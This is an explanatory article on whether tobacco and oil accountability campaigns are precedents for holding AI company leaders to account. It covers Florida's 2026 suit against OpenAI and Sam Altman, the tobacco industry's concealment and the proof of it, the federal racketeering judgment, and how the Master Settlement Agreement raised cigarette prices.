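# Accountability campaigns against tobacco and fossil-fuel executives as precedents for targeting AI leaders

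## What is being compared, and why?

Since the 1950s, campaigners, journalists, lawyers and legislators in the United States have tried to hold the leaders of tobacco companies accountable for hiding from the public what they knew about smoking. A similar effort against oil companies, over climate change, grew after 2015. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies are the newest target, and many of the people campaigning against them cite the effort against tobacco companies as the model.

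On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state accused the company of concealing serious risks while aggressively marketing ChatGPT, according to PBS News Hour's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). A week later the journalist Alina Maria Stan, in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026), placed the suit in a series of lawsuits that began in the 1990s, when almost every US state sued the cigarette makers, and had recently extended to social media companies.

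The comparison also comes from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, named cigarette companies in a November 2025 television interview as the example to avoid. Ten months later he told an interviewer that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks, a remark CBS News used in the headline of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Cigarette makers spent decades disputing that their product was dangerous, whereas several AI leaders have publicly warned that their own companies' technology could cause serious harm. The hardest question the comparison raises is whether a precedent built on denial fits leaders who have given such warnings.

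Tobacco is an appealing precedent partly because the states won settlements that, according to Stan, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and transformed how companies marketed and sold cigarettes. It also appeals because little law has been written for AI. At the time of Amodei's 2025 interview, Congress had not required commercial developers to test their systems for safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, but consumer protection statutes and old common-law claims already existed.

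Some people study other industries without looking for someone to blame. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) drew on case studies from consumer products and energy. They concluded that governments should use industry's expertise but check its safety claims independently, a lesson that would hold even if every executive involved were honest.

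### The concealment model

When people say that an industry is behaving "like tobacco", they usually have a particular sequence of events in mind. The concealment model is a name for that sequence, and it has five elements:

1. Knowledge: the company's leaders know, or have strong reason to believe, that the product causes harm.
2. Public denial: they deny the harm, cast doubt on it or leave it out of what they tell the public.
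3. Reliance: customers, regulators or legislators believe them and act on that belief.
4. Harm: people suffer the damage that the leaders knew about.
5. Proof from inside documents: memos, research reports or sworn testimony later show what the leaders knew, and when.

Knowledge separates a lie from a mistake, and proving it depends on dates and names. A memo proves little if its author wrote it after the denial, or if it never reached anyone with authority. Reliance is often harder to show. After the US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, cigarette companies could argue in court that smokers had heard of the danger and chosen to smoke anyway. The harm must also come from the danger the company concealed, since hiding one danger does not make a company a liar about another. Internal documents are only evidence of the wrong, but without them a company's knowledge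 tends to remain a suspicion, which is why campaigners work so hard to obtain them.

Current charges against AI companies rest on different parts of this sequence. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) covers nearly all of it, alleging that OpenAI's own scientists urged precautions, that the company told families ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, that consumers relied on those assurances and that minors were harmed. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both Anthropic and OpenAI, made a narrower charge in September 2026. As summarized in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), he said the industry understands the potential risks and is moving ahead anyway. This is an accusation of recklessness, which could be true even if a company had never lied. The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2026) emphasizes deception in *We've been here before!*,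 arguing that AI companies are knowingly misleading the public to sell products, as companies in other industries did before them.

Florida's lawyers also use open warnings against the people who gave them. They plead that OpenAI and Altman know of ChatGPT's potential for harm, up to and including human extinction, "according to them". An open warning supplies the first element of the model, knowledge. It also weakens the second, concealment, but only for the danger the speaker mentioned. A chief executive can speak frankly about extinction and still say too little about what a chatbot might tell a suicidal teenager.

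### Product, company or person

Accountability campaigns can target a product, a company or a named person. Measures against a product, such as a cigarette tax, a warning label or an age limit, work the same way whoever runs the firm, and they don't require proof that anyone lied. Measures against a company seek money, a court order or a binding contract, which outlast a change of management. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits targeted companies when they sued to stop the development of certain advanced AI systems. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI as the developers concerned. Measures against a person try to make the individual who made a decision bear some of its consequences, through a judgment, public shaming or the loss of a job.

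In public argument, people conflate the three. According to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that "Sam Altman and ChatGPT" had put the AI race ahead of children's safety. He blamed a person and a product there, but not the company, OpenAI. The state's lawyers were more careful. They brought nine of their ten claims against both Altman and OpenAI, but brought the tenth, fraudulent misrepresentation, against OpenAI alone. That claim is the closest to the concealment model because it combines a false assurance, knowledge, reliance and harm.

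### Four families of tactic

Lawsuits seek money or a court order to change conduct. Forced disclosure makes documents and testimony public against a company's wishes, as when an employee leaks a file, a legislative committee questions executives under oath, or an investigator issues a subpoena (a legal order to produce documents or testify). Public campaigns try to change public opinion through advertising, protest and the press. Health campaigners use "denormalisation" to mean campaigning that makes an industry's conduct, and not only its product, socially unacceptable. Investors apply pressure as owners by proposing resolutions, voting against directors, nominating their own board candidates or selling their shares.

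These tactics reinforce one another. A lawsuit brings out internal documents, journalists and campaigners publish them, and the publicity encourages others to sue. For example, Florida's lawyers quoted diary entries that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read aloud to a jury a few weeks earlier in Elon Musk's separate suit against the company.

When tactics overlap, it is hard to tell which one caused a result. If smoking falls in the same years as a settlement, a tax rise and an advertising campaign, any or all of them may have contributed. Better evidence comes from comparing people or places that one tactic reached with similar ones it did not reach.

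### The legal vocabulary

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. A company cannot withhold documents just because they are embarrassing, although it can usually withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. The public may not see what is handed over, because judges often let the parties keep documents confidential. If the case settles early, the documents can stay confidential unless the plaintiffs bargain for their release.

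A deceptive-practices law is a consumer protection statute that lets a state sue over misleading or unfair business conduct. Under the test that the Florida Attorney General takes from the state's supreme court, a deceptive act is a representation, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. A company can therefore break the law by staying silent. Florida can also collect penalties for wilful violations, and the statute treats a violation as wilful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. This standard is lower than the concealment model's, because a company might owe penalties even if its executives never read an alarming memo, as long as careful executives would have read it.

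Public nuisance is a legal claim that someone has unreasonably interfered with a right shared by the whole public. Standard examples are blocking a highway and polluting a river. States like the claim because a court can order the defendant to pay for fixing the problem. Florida's lawyers define it broadly, as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health. Courts disagree about whether it covers lawful consumer products. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million award against the drug company Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that the state's nuisance law did not extend to making, marketing and selling them.

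A harm is foreseeable if the defendant could reasonably have expected that general kind of harm, even if they could not have predicted the particular victim or the exact chain of events. An engineer's written warning from before a product's launch is good evidence of foreseeability. A chief executive's speech about danger might be too, if it concerned the same kind of harm.

Courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to punish a defendant, often one who knew of a danger and went ahead. Internal documents matter most when a court considers these damages, because they can show that an apparent accident resulted from a choice. Florida's lawyers allege a "conscious disregard" for people's lives and safety and ask for punitive damages.

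### What counts as a change in behaviour

A campaign can win in court or in the newspapers without changing what an industry does. Real change shows up in prices, marketing, products, emissions, lobbying, disclosure and leadership. A tobacco company changes its behaviour when it charges more for cigarettes or stops advertising where teenagers will see it. An oil company changes when it cuts emissions, including those from the fuel it sells, or stops paying trade groups to fight climate laws. For a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind), comparable changes would include holding back an unsafe model, checking users' ages, letting outside testers publish what they find and dropping its opposition to a safety bill.

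A fine is not itself a change in behaviour, because a company can pay it and carry on. Florida's statute caps the civil penalty at $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court found 100,000 violations, the cap would be $1 billion, about 0.12% of the $850 billion at which the state's own lawyers value OpenAI. A million violations would raise it to $10 billion, so the cap depends heavily on what the court counts as one violation. A payment can still lead a company to change its behaviour. After settling with the states in 1998, the cigarette companies raised their prices to cover what they owed, and people buy fewer cigarettes when cigarettes cost more.

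Resignations need the same care, because the successor inherits the same products, investors and competitors, and may well make the same decisions. New leadership counts when the new executives or directors have the power to decide differently and use it. A company can sometimes deal with bad headlines by changing its name. Philip Morris's parent company renamed itself Altria in 2003, and its tobacco business kept selling Marlboro.

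### From 1953 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1953 | The heads of leading US cigarette companies meet in New York to plan a joint response to research linking smoking with cancer. |
| 1964 | The US Surgeon General reports that smoking causes lung cancer. |
| 1977 | A senior Exxon scientist briefs the oil company's top managers on global warming from fossil fuels. |
| 1994 | Seven tobacco chief executives testify before Congress, and Mississippi becomes the first state to sue the industry over the cost of treating smokers. |
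| 1998 | Forty-six states and the largest US cigarette companies sign the Master Settlement Agreement, a contract in which the companies agree to pay the states and limit their marketing. |
| 2000 | A foundation that the settlement created launches national advertisements attacking the tobacco industry's conduct. |
| 2006 | A federal judge rules that the major cigarette companies deceived the public for decades. |
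| 2015 | InsideClimate News and the *Los Angeles Times* publish investigations of Exxon's early climate research. |
| 2021 | The small investment fund Engine No. 1 wins three seats on ExxonMobil's board. |
| 2023 | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sign a statement that AI poses a risk of human extinction. |
| 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI and Altman in June, and four nonprofits sue over advanced AI development in November. |

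The Master Settlement Agreement came 45 years after the cigarette makers' meeting, and the newspaper investigations came 38 years after the Exxon briefing. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Florida sued three and a half years later. Plaintiffs in the AI cases therefore have individual tragedies and recent papers, whereas the states that sued the tobacco industry had decades of mortality statistics. The AI defendants are also still in charge. Altman runs OpenAI and can change what it sells, while few of the men who met in 1953 were alive by 1998.

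## What did tobacco executives know, and how was it proved?

### The Plaza Hotel and the "Frank Statement"

In December 1953 the cancer researcher Ernst Wynder and two colleagues reported that cigarette tar painted on the backs of mice produced tumours. Doctors had been linking smoking with lung cancer for more than a decade, but the mouse experiment alarmed smokers and investors. In mid-December the presidents of American Tobacco, R.J. Reynolds, Philip Morris, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to agree on a response.

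The tobacco executives decided to jointly hire a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, and not to compete on safety. No company was to advertise a filter, a longer cigarette or a better tobacco as less likely to cause "you-know-what", a phrase from the firm's planning memo, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit recounted in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2009). John Hill, who ran the firm, also persuaded the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, because they could use it to amplify sceptics' doubts, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*.

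On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. Its fourteen sponsors were the five companies from the Plaza meeting, some smaller manufacturers, and associations of tobacco growers and warehouse owners. The presidents signed it by name, including Paul Hahn of American Tobacco and Edward Darr of Reynolds. Liggett, another large manufacturer, did not join at first. The sponsors said that nobody had proved that smoking was a cause of lung cancer and that they believed their products were not injurious to health. They promised to fund disinterested research and to tell the public the results.

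In public, the presidents discussed lung cancer as an open scientific question, while in private their advisers avoided writing the word "cancer." This is weak evidence that they knew smoking caused it, since a euphemism can reflect fear of bad publicity as easily as belief. Judge Gladys Kessler's 2006 decision in the federal government's fraud case against the industry, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, found that scientists reached a consensus only with the Surgeon General's report of 1964, but that the companies had recognized the growing evidence internally before then and denied it in public. A tobacco president could perhaps have defended the sentence about proof in January 1954. The promises about research are much harder to defend, because of what the companies did next.

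### The research council

To carry out those promises, the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. They announced in a press release that March that doctors and scientists independent of the industry would set its research policy. But according to the government's evidence at trial, company executives sat on the council's board, and the council paid for "special projects" intended to produce favourable results and friendly expert witnesses for lawsuits.

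The companies had also created a trade association, the Tobacco Institute, to speak for them. On 1 May 1972 Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist there, wrote to its president, Horace Kornegay, that for nearly twenty years the industry had followed a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch, an online encyclopedia of corporate influence, quotes the passage from Kessler's findings. Panzer listed the encouragement of scientific research as part of the strategy. William Kloepfer, the institute's vice president of public relations, had warned an earlier president, Earle Clements, more bluntly that the industry's basic position was open to the charge that "we are making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

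Panzer and Kloepfer worked for a trade association, and their letters do not show what the head of any cigarette company believed. Better evidence on that point comes from Philip Morris. In a televised interview in 1971, its president, Joseph Cullman, denied that cigarettes posed a hazard to pregnant women or their infants. Two years earlier, Helmut Wakeham, the company's vice president for research, had given him information that contradicted this.

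### Operation Berkshire

By the 1970s tobacco companies faced regulators in many countries, and campaigners could use a concession in one country against the industry in the next. Tony Garrett, chairman of Britain's Imperial Tobacco, invited the heads of Philip Morris, British American Tobacco, R.J. Reynolds, Rothmans, Reemtsma and Gallaher to an English country house in June 1977. Their plan, known as Operation Berkshire, was meant to stop companies and countries from "being picked off one by one".

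The seven chief executives created the International Committee on Smoking Issues. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* (McDaniel, Intinarelli and Malone, 2008) reconstructs its history from about 1,000 internal documents. Members endorsed the common position that there was a "controversy" about smoking and health and that only more research could establish whether smoking caused disease. They agreed to "hold the line on admissions" to their governments and to resist "strenuously" any warning label implying that smoking caused disease.

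Also in 1977, Alexander Holtzman, a lawyer at Philip Morris, told the company's president, Joseph Cullman, that research sponsored by several tobacco companies had concluded that exposure to cigarette smoke causes emphysema. The D.C. Circuit described this message as a "warning". At about the same time, Philip Morris was helping to found a committee devoted to the "controversy", part of which the industry-funded research had helped to settle.

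Advisers in the committee's medical working party criticized several position papers as biased and inaccurate, and thought the plan to pursue only research with favourable results "unethical" and "downright stupid". The board, which included each founding company's chief executive, disbanded the working party in September 1979. The committee also hired a British firm, METRA, to study what drives cigarette sales. METRA found that higher prices led people to smoke less and refused to abandon the finding, so the committee, fearing that governments would raise prices, kept the result from the European Commission. McDaniel and colleagues think their account probably understates what the committee did, because tobacco companies have a history of destroying documents.

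### Seven answers under oath

Almost none of this was public on 14 April 1994, when seven tobacco chief executives testified together under oath before a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked each in turn to answer yes or no to whether he believed that nicotine was not addictive. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998) gives their answers.

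| Executive | Company | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| William Campbell | Philip Morris USA | "I believe nicotine is not addictive, yes." |
| James Johnston | R.J. Reynolds | Cigarettes and nicotine "clearly do not meet the classic definitions of addiction." |
| Joseph Taddeo | U.S. Tobacco | "I don't believe that nicotine or our products are addictive." |
| Edward Horrigan | Liggett | "I believe that nicotine is not addictive." |
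| Andrew Tisch | Lorillard | "I believe that nicotine is not addictive." |
| Thomas Sandefur | Brown & Williamson | "I believe that nicotine is not addictive." |
| Donald Johnston | American Tobacco | "And I too, believe that nicotine is not addictive." |

Six of the seven executives stated a belief, as Wyden had asked them to. Such a statement is a lie only if the speaker privately thinks otherwise, which a colleague's memo cannot prove. Federal prosecutors later investigated possible perjury and charged none of them. Only James Johnston relied on a definition of addiction rather than stating a belief, adding that cigarettes cause no intoxication. The Surgeon General's 1964 report gave him some support, since it had called smoking a habit and not an addiction, but the Surgeon General had reversed that judgment in 1988, six years before Johnston testified.

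Elsewhere in the hearing, Campbell flatly told the subcommittee that smoking was not addictive and that Philip Morris did not manipulate or independently control the nicotine in its products, according to the transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*. Tisch said he had looked at the data and "it does not convince me that smoking causes death", as the Los Angeles Times reported the next day in *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994). All the executives acknowledged that their companies could adjust nicotine concentrations by blending different tobaccos, but said they did it for taste.

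Even an unqualified statement could be hard to disprove. James Johnston testified that Reynolds did not survey anyone under 18. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids countered with a 1976 Reynolds survey of more than 11,000 teenagers aged 14 to 17, which came to light in a California lawsuit. The survey is damning about the company's past, but it was 18 years old when Johnston testified, and his claim was in the present tense.

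Waxman's subcommittee had more trouble getting documents than answers. The executives agreed under pressure to hand over animal research, notes and internal memos. When Johnston sought an exception for trade secrets, Waxman threatened him with a subpoena. In June 1994 Waxman wrote to Philip Morris asking for its papers on nicotine manipulation. More than a year later he told the House, in remarks printed in the Congressional Record, that the company had refused with minor exceptions. By then Republicans had won control of the House, and Congress had apparently stopped investigating the industry.

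### How the papers came out

Leaks exposed the industry's files sooner. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's files. Within weeks of the hearing, *The New York Times* and other newspapers published internal industry documents that contradicted the sworn statements, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Cartoonists Take Up Smoking*. An anonymous sender also mailed about 4,000 pages to Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. The university put them online in 1995, after Brown & Williamson failed in court to recover them.

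One of the Brown & Williamson papers was a July 1963 memo by Addison Yeaman, the company's general counsel. He wrote that nicotine is addictive and that the company was therefore "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Sandefur was running the same company 31 years later when he told Wyden that he believed nicotine was not addictive. The memo does not show that Sandefur had read it, but it does show that the company's top lawyer had treated the question as settled.

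Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's head of research until the company fired him in 1993, said that Sandefur had privately described the company's business as delivering nicotine. He said this in a 1995 deposition for Mississippi's lawsuit and in an interview that CBS broadcast in February 1996. He also claimed that the company knowingly used carcinogens in its products. A senator who had the interview printed in the Congressional Record said that, if the allegations were true, such conduct was "absolutely unconscionable".

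Brown & Williamson sued Wigand for breaking a confidentiality agreement and compiled a dossier attacking his character. It could not discredit a 1963 memo in the same way, because the company's own general counsel had written it.

The largest release came from Minnesota, which sued the industry in 1994 together with the health insurer Blue Cross. The state's lawyers demanded the companies' files in bulk through discovery, and the court ordered the American companies to put the documents they produced in a depository in the state. The judge also ordered them to surrender about 39,000 documents that they had withheld by claiming attorney-client privilege, which does not cover communications used to further a fraud. The parties settled in May 1998, before the jury reached a verdict, and the settlement opened the depository to the public. By 2008, according to McDaniel and colleagues, lawsuits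 against the industry had brought out more than 47 million pages.

The papers were stronger evidence than testimony because they were written for colleagues, not for a court. An executive asked in 1994 what he knew in 1977 can forget, choose a convenient definition, or answer with what he believes instead. Holtzman's warning to Cullman has a date, an author and a recipient, so a lawyer can use it to compare what Philip Morris knew with what it told the public afterwards.

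Single documents can also mislead, because a campaigner who picks the worst sentences from millions of pages may be quoting employees whose views were unusual. The archive was large enough for researchers to check whether a damaging memo was typical. Testimony from insiders also helped. William Farone, a scientist who worked at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified in the federal case that he had never talked with a scientist there who denied that smoking caused disease. He said that when he discussed the evidence with executives, they asked how the company should respond, not whether the science was valid.

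### The 2006 judgment

The federal government sued on 22 September 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress wrote to fight organized crime. It brought four claims. Judge Kessler dismissed the two that sought to recover federal spending on smokers' medical care, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. In the other two, the government accused the defendants of running an enterprise through a pattern of racketeering, in the form of fraud by mail, telephone and broadcast, and of conspiring to do so. Because this was a civil case, the government had to show only that its allegations were more likely true than not.

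The government named eleven organizations as defendants and no individuals. Nine were tobacco companies: Philip Morris and its parent (now Altria), Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard, Liggett, American Tobacco and two British American Tobacco companies. The other two were the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute. Kessler dismissed one of the British American Tobacco companies because her court had no jurisdiction over it.

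Kessler heard the case without a jury. The trial began in September 2004 and lasted nine months. The court heard 84 witnesses in person and received written testimony from 162, along with almost 14,000 exhibits. Her opinion of 17 August 2006 contains more than 4,000 findings of fact, according to Public Citizen's *Read a federal judge's opinion in the government's RICO litigation*. JURIST's *Judge rules tobacco industry liable in racketeering lawsuit* (2006) gives its length as 1,742 pages, though another posted copy has 1,682.

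She found that the defendants had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers and potential smokers. They had falsely denied that smoking and secondhand smoke cause disease, that nicotine is addictive, that they controlled nicotine levels to keep people smoking, and that they marketed to young people. They had sold "light" and low-tar cigarettes as less harmful, although their own researchers knew that smokers compensated by inhaling more deeply or smoking more. They had also suppressed research and documents to keep the truth from the public and to protect themselves in court.

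In her introduction, which the Hong Kong campaign group Clear The Air reposted in *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Kessler wrote that the defendants had known many of these facts "for at least 50 years or more". She put much of the blame on lawyers, who she said had directed scientists' research, vetted their papers and carried out policies of destroying documents.

Judge Kessler ruled that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. She also found that Liggett had withdrawn from the conspiracy. Liggett had admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and it had helped state and federal lawyers against the other companies. She therefore imposed no order on Liggett, so the company got some benefit from admitting the truth, even though it did so late.

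The judgment required less proof of reliance than the concealment model does. The companies argued that their denials could not have mattered to a reasonable person because everyone already knew smoking was dangerous. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument on appeal in 2009. It held that under the federal fraud statutes, a false statement must concern something a reasonable buyer would consider important, but the government need not show that any smoker believed it or bought cigarettes because of it. An individual smoker suing for damages usually has to prove more.

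### What the judge found about executives

Although no executive was a defendant, the case depended on what executives knew. Fraud requires intent to deceive, and a corporation can form intent only through the people who work for it. The D.C. Circuit therefore looked at the state of mind of the officers and employees who "made, ordered, or approved the statement".

Kessler found that chief executives and other senior officials made or approved statements they knew to be false or misleading. She had direct evidence of that knowledge in a few cases, such as Cullman's 1971 interview, but mostly she inferred it. Over decades, the companies' scientists had established that smoking caused disease and that nicotine was addictive, staff had circulated the results in memos and reports, and executives had built their strategies around them. She thought it "absurd to believe" that such senior people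 did not know their public statements were false.

The companies objected that Kessler had added up what many employees knew and attributed the total to the firm, without finding that any one person meant to deceive. The appeals judges doubted that "collective intent" was sound law and noted that Kessler had sometimes used the phrase, but they upheld her decision because she had also relied on a proper ground. Reckless disregard for the truth was enough to show intent, so a judge could infer that a chief executive meant to deceive if he publicly denied that smoking was addictive after his company's research had established it and internal memos had acknowledged it, even if those memos might never have reached him.

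In July 2004, before the trial, Kessler found that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers "at the highest corporate level" had violated her order to preserve documents. She fined the company $2.75 million, or $250,000 for each of them, and barred all eleven from testifying.

The appeals court upheld the core of the judgment. It sent the case back so that the two trade bodies, which had by then been dissolved, could be dismissed, and it did not rule on the companies' challenges over marketing to young people. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010. The findings about executives stood, but they counted against the companies. Cullman and the other executives had never been sued, so the court entered no judgment against them.

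## Which lawsuits changed how tobacco companies behaved?

The lawsuits that states began filing in 1994 changed the tobacco companies most, mainly by making cigarettes more expensive. The federal fraud case produced a far more detailed account of what the companies had done, but it cost them much less. Smokers who sued on their own won almost nothing in forty years of litigation.

### Why smokers lost

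Smokers began suing cigarette makers in 1954. Over the next four decades they filed hundreds of personal injury suits, and no individual plaintiff prevailed (Engstrom and Rabin, *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation*, 2021).

The companies' lawyers argued that smokers were to blame because they had known the danger and accepted it. Under a doctrine called assumption of risk, a person who does this may recover no damages. According to a legal opinion published by the Norwegian government, this defence "hovered like a storm cloud" over every smoker's claim. It got stronger after 1966, when federal law put a warning on every pack. But it was hard to reconcile with the companies' assurances to customers that nobody had proved smoking was dangerous.

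The companies also tried to wear down the people who sued them by driving up the cost of each case and never offering a settlement (Rabin, 1992, *A Sociolegal History of the Tobacco Tort Litigation*). Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker who died of lung cancer in 1984, came closest to beating them. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000, although it found her 80% responsible for her own illness. An appeals court threw out the award, and her family dropped the case in 1992, after their lawyers had spent several times the amount of the award.

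### The states sue for their own bills

In May 1994, Mississippi sued the tobacco companies to recover what it had spent treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, which states partly fund. Because the plaintiff was a state and not a smoker, the companies could not tell a jury that the plaintiff had chosen the risk.

The states could also prove harm with statistics about everyone they insured, while a smoker had to show that cigarettes had caused her own cancer. Economists whom Massachusetts had hired as experts estimated that smoking accounted for about 7% of the state's adult Medicaid spending from 1992 to 1998 (Gruber, Hartman and colleagues, 2002, *The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement*). They compared the medical care used by current smokers, former smokers and people who had never smoked, adjusting for other differences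 between them.

The companies also could not easily wear down the states. The states hired private lawyers who paid the litigation expenses themselves and would have absorbed the loss if the lawsuits failed, according to the American Museum of Tort Law's *Taking on Big Tobacco*.

Critics thought the legal theory was absurd. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, published a parody in which an injured skier sues every ski manufacturer in proportion to its sales in his state. His only evidence that the skis were defective is that skiers break their legs more often than other people, and the judge dismisses the case. The parody has a point, because statistics can show that a product does harm but not that its maker did anything wrong. To prove wrongdoing, the states needed the industry's internal documents. No state's case reached a verdict, so it's hard to know how well the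 theory would have done at trial.

### Liggett breaks ranks

The companies' strategy of never settling worked only if all of them stuck to it. Bennett LeBow, a financier, controlled Liggett, which had about 2% of the cigarette market. In March 1996 he settled with five states and with lawyers for a proposed nationwide class of smokers. A year later he settled with 22 states on much more damaging terms. Liggett acknowledged that smoking causes cancer and that nicotine is addictive, and agreed to pay the states a quarter of its pretax profits for 25 years. It also agreed to let its employees testify and to hand over internal documents, including papers from its meetings with the other companies' lawyers. The other companies went to court to keep the papers from those meetings secret.

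LeBow had business reasons for doing this. Liggett was small enough that one large verdict could have bankrupted it, and he had been trying to arrange a merger with R.J. Reynolds, whose owners might have welcomed a way out of the lawsuits. *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry* (Sloan, Mathews and Trogdon, 2004) examined five cigarette makers. An investor who put $100 into Liggett's parent company at the start of 1990 had $898 by the end of 2002, the best result of the five. Shares in small companies swing widely, so this is poor evidence that confessing helped shareholders, but it does suggest that a company could survive it.

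In June 1997, three months after Liggett's second settlement, the larger companies agreed to a national deal worth $368.5 billion. The deal needed an act of Congress, and the legislation failed in the Senate a year later. By then, Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had settled separately. The remaining states then negotiated a contract that did not need Congress's approval.

### What the companies signed

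Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard and Brown & Williamson signed the Master Settlement Agreement on 23 November 1998 with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. More than 45 tobacco companies eventually joined, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *The Master Settlement Agreement*. The companies admitted no wrongdoing.

News reports put the settlement at $206 billion over 25 years. Gruber and colleagues valued the payments through 2025 at about $105 billion, after discounting money that arrives later. The main annual payment began at $4.5 billion in 2000 and rose to $9 billion from 2018, with no end date. An auditor adjusts these base amounts upward for inflation and downward when cigarette sales fall. The states had received $171.2 billion by late 2025, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, and the four states that settled earlier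 had received another $37.2 billion. Some companies have withheld money they say they do not owe, and disputes continue. The Seattle Medium's *Washington State To Receive $66 Million From Philip Morris In Tobacco Settlement* describes the agreement that ended one long-running dispute.

The *Master Settlement Agreement* bans many tobacco marketing practices. The companies may not target people under 18, use cartoons, or put a brand name on a stadium. They had to take down their billboards and their advertisements on buses and trains, stop selling clothing with cigarette brands on it, and stop paying for cigarettes to appear in films. Each may sponsor one event a year under a brand name, but not a concert or a football game. They can still advertise in magazines and shops, and offer discounts.

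Other terms deal with the conduct the documents had exposed. The companies had to dissolve the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research. They may not misrepresent the health effects of their products or agree with one another to suppress research. They had to post the documents from the state lawsuits online and maintain the websites until 2010. They also promised not to oppose certain state laws meant to keep tobacco from minors, but kept the right to fight tobacco taxes. They paid for a foundation to run anti-smoking advertisements, on condition that its education fund not pay for personal attacks.

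The agreement protected the people who had run the companies. The states released their claims against past and present officers and directors as well as the companies, so they could no longer try to make Joseph Cullman or the seven men who testified in 1994 repay any of the medical costs. If a company breaks the agreement, a court may penalize the company but not "any employee, officer or director".

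The states did not release the claims of individual smokers (Public Health Law Center, 2019). With the documents public, some smokers began to win. In 2002 a Los Angeles jury ordered Philip Morris to pay $28 billion in punitive damages to one woman, Betty Bullock. According to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, the jurors reasoned that only one in 28,000 Californians with a tobacco-related disease ever sues, so they multiplied a typical award of $1 million by 28,000. The judge cut the damages to $28 million.

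### From a yearly payment to the price of a pack

The most effective part of the agreement was probably the payment formula. Each company's share depends on how many cigarettes it sells, so the payments work like a tax on each pack, which companies usually pass on to their customers. If a company had owed a fixed sum instead, selling fewer packs would not have reduced its debt, and its shareholders would have borne most of the cost.

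Gruber and colleagues' figures show how the payments affected prices and sales:

1. The two main payments due in 2000 had base amounts of $4.5 billion and about $2.47 billion, or roughly $7 billion together.
2. Americans bought 23.8 billion packs in 1998. If sales then fell by about 8%, they would have bought about 22 billion, and $7 billion spread over 22 billion packs is about 32 cents a pack.
3. The companies raised prices by 45 cents in November 1998, immediately after settling. The average pack went from $1.97 to $2.42, an increase of about 20% if measured against the midpoint of the two prices.
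4. Economists estimate that the price elasticity of demand for cigarettes is about −0.4, which means that a 1% rise in price reduces sales by 0.4%. A 20% rise should therefore reduce them by about 8%.

Sales actually fell by about 6.5% in 1999. Other things affected sales that year, but the prediction was reasonably close.

The 45-cent increase was larger than the 32-cent cost partly because the companies also owed money to the four states that had settled earlier. They also used the settlement to raise their margins. Sloan and colleagues put the cost of all the settlements in 1999 at 40 cents a pack, but the price rose by 73 cents between 1998 and 1999, or 64 cents after allowing for more generous coupons and promotions.

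They could do this because a few large companies sold most of the cigarettes and all faced the same new cost at the same time. Each could raise its price without much fear that the others would undercut it. *Public Policy and Market Competition* tested whether the companies' prices after the settlement were consistent with collusion and could not rule collusion out. This doesn't prove that anyone conspired, since companies can follow one another's prices without discussing them.

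### What happened to smoking and profits

Gruber and colleagues forecast that smoking would be about 11% lower in 2003 than it would have been without the settlement, and 13% lower in 2025. They attributed most of the reduction to higher prices and the rest to the anti-smoking advertisements the settlement paid for. They assumed that the marketing bans would have no effect, because billboards, transit advertisements and sponsorship had made up less than a tenth of the industry's marketing budget and the companies could spend the money elsewhere.

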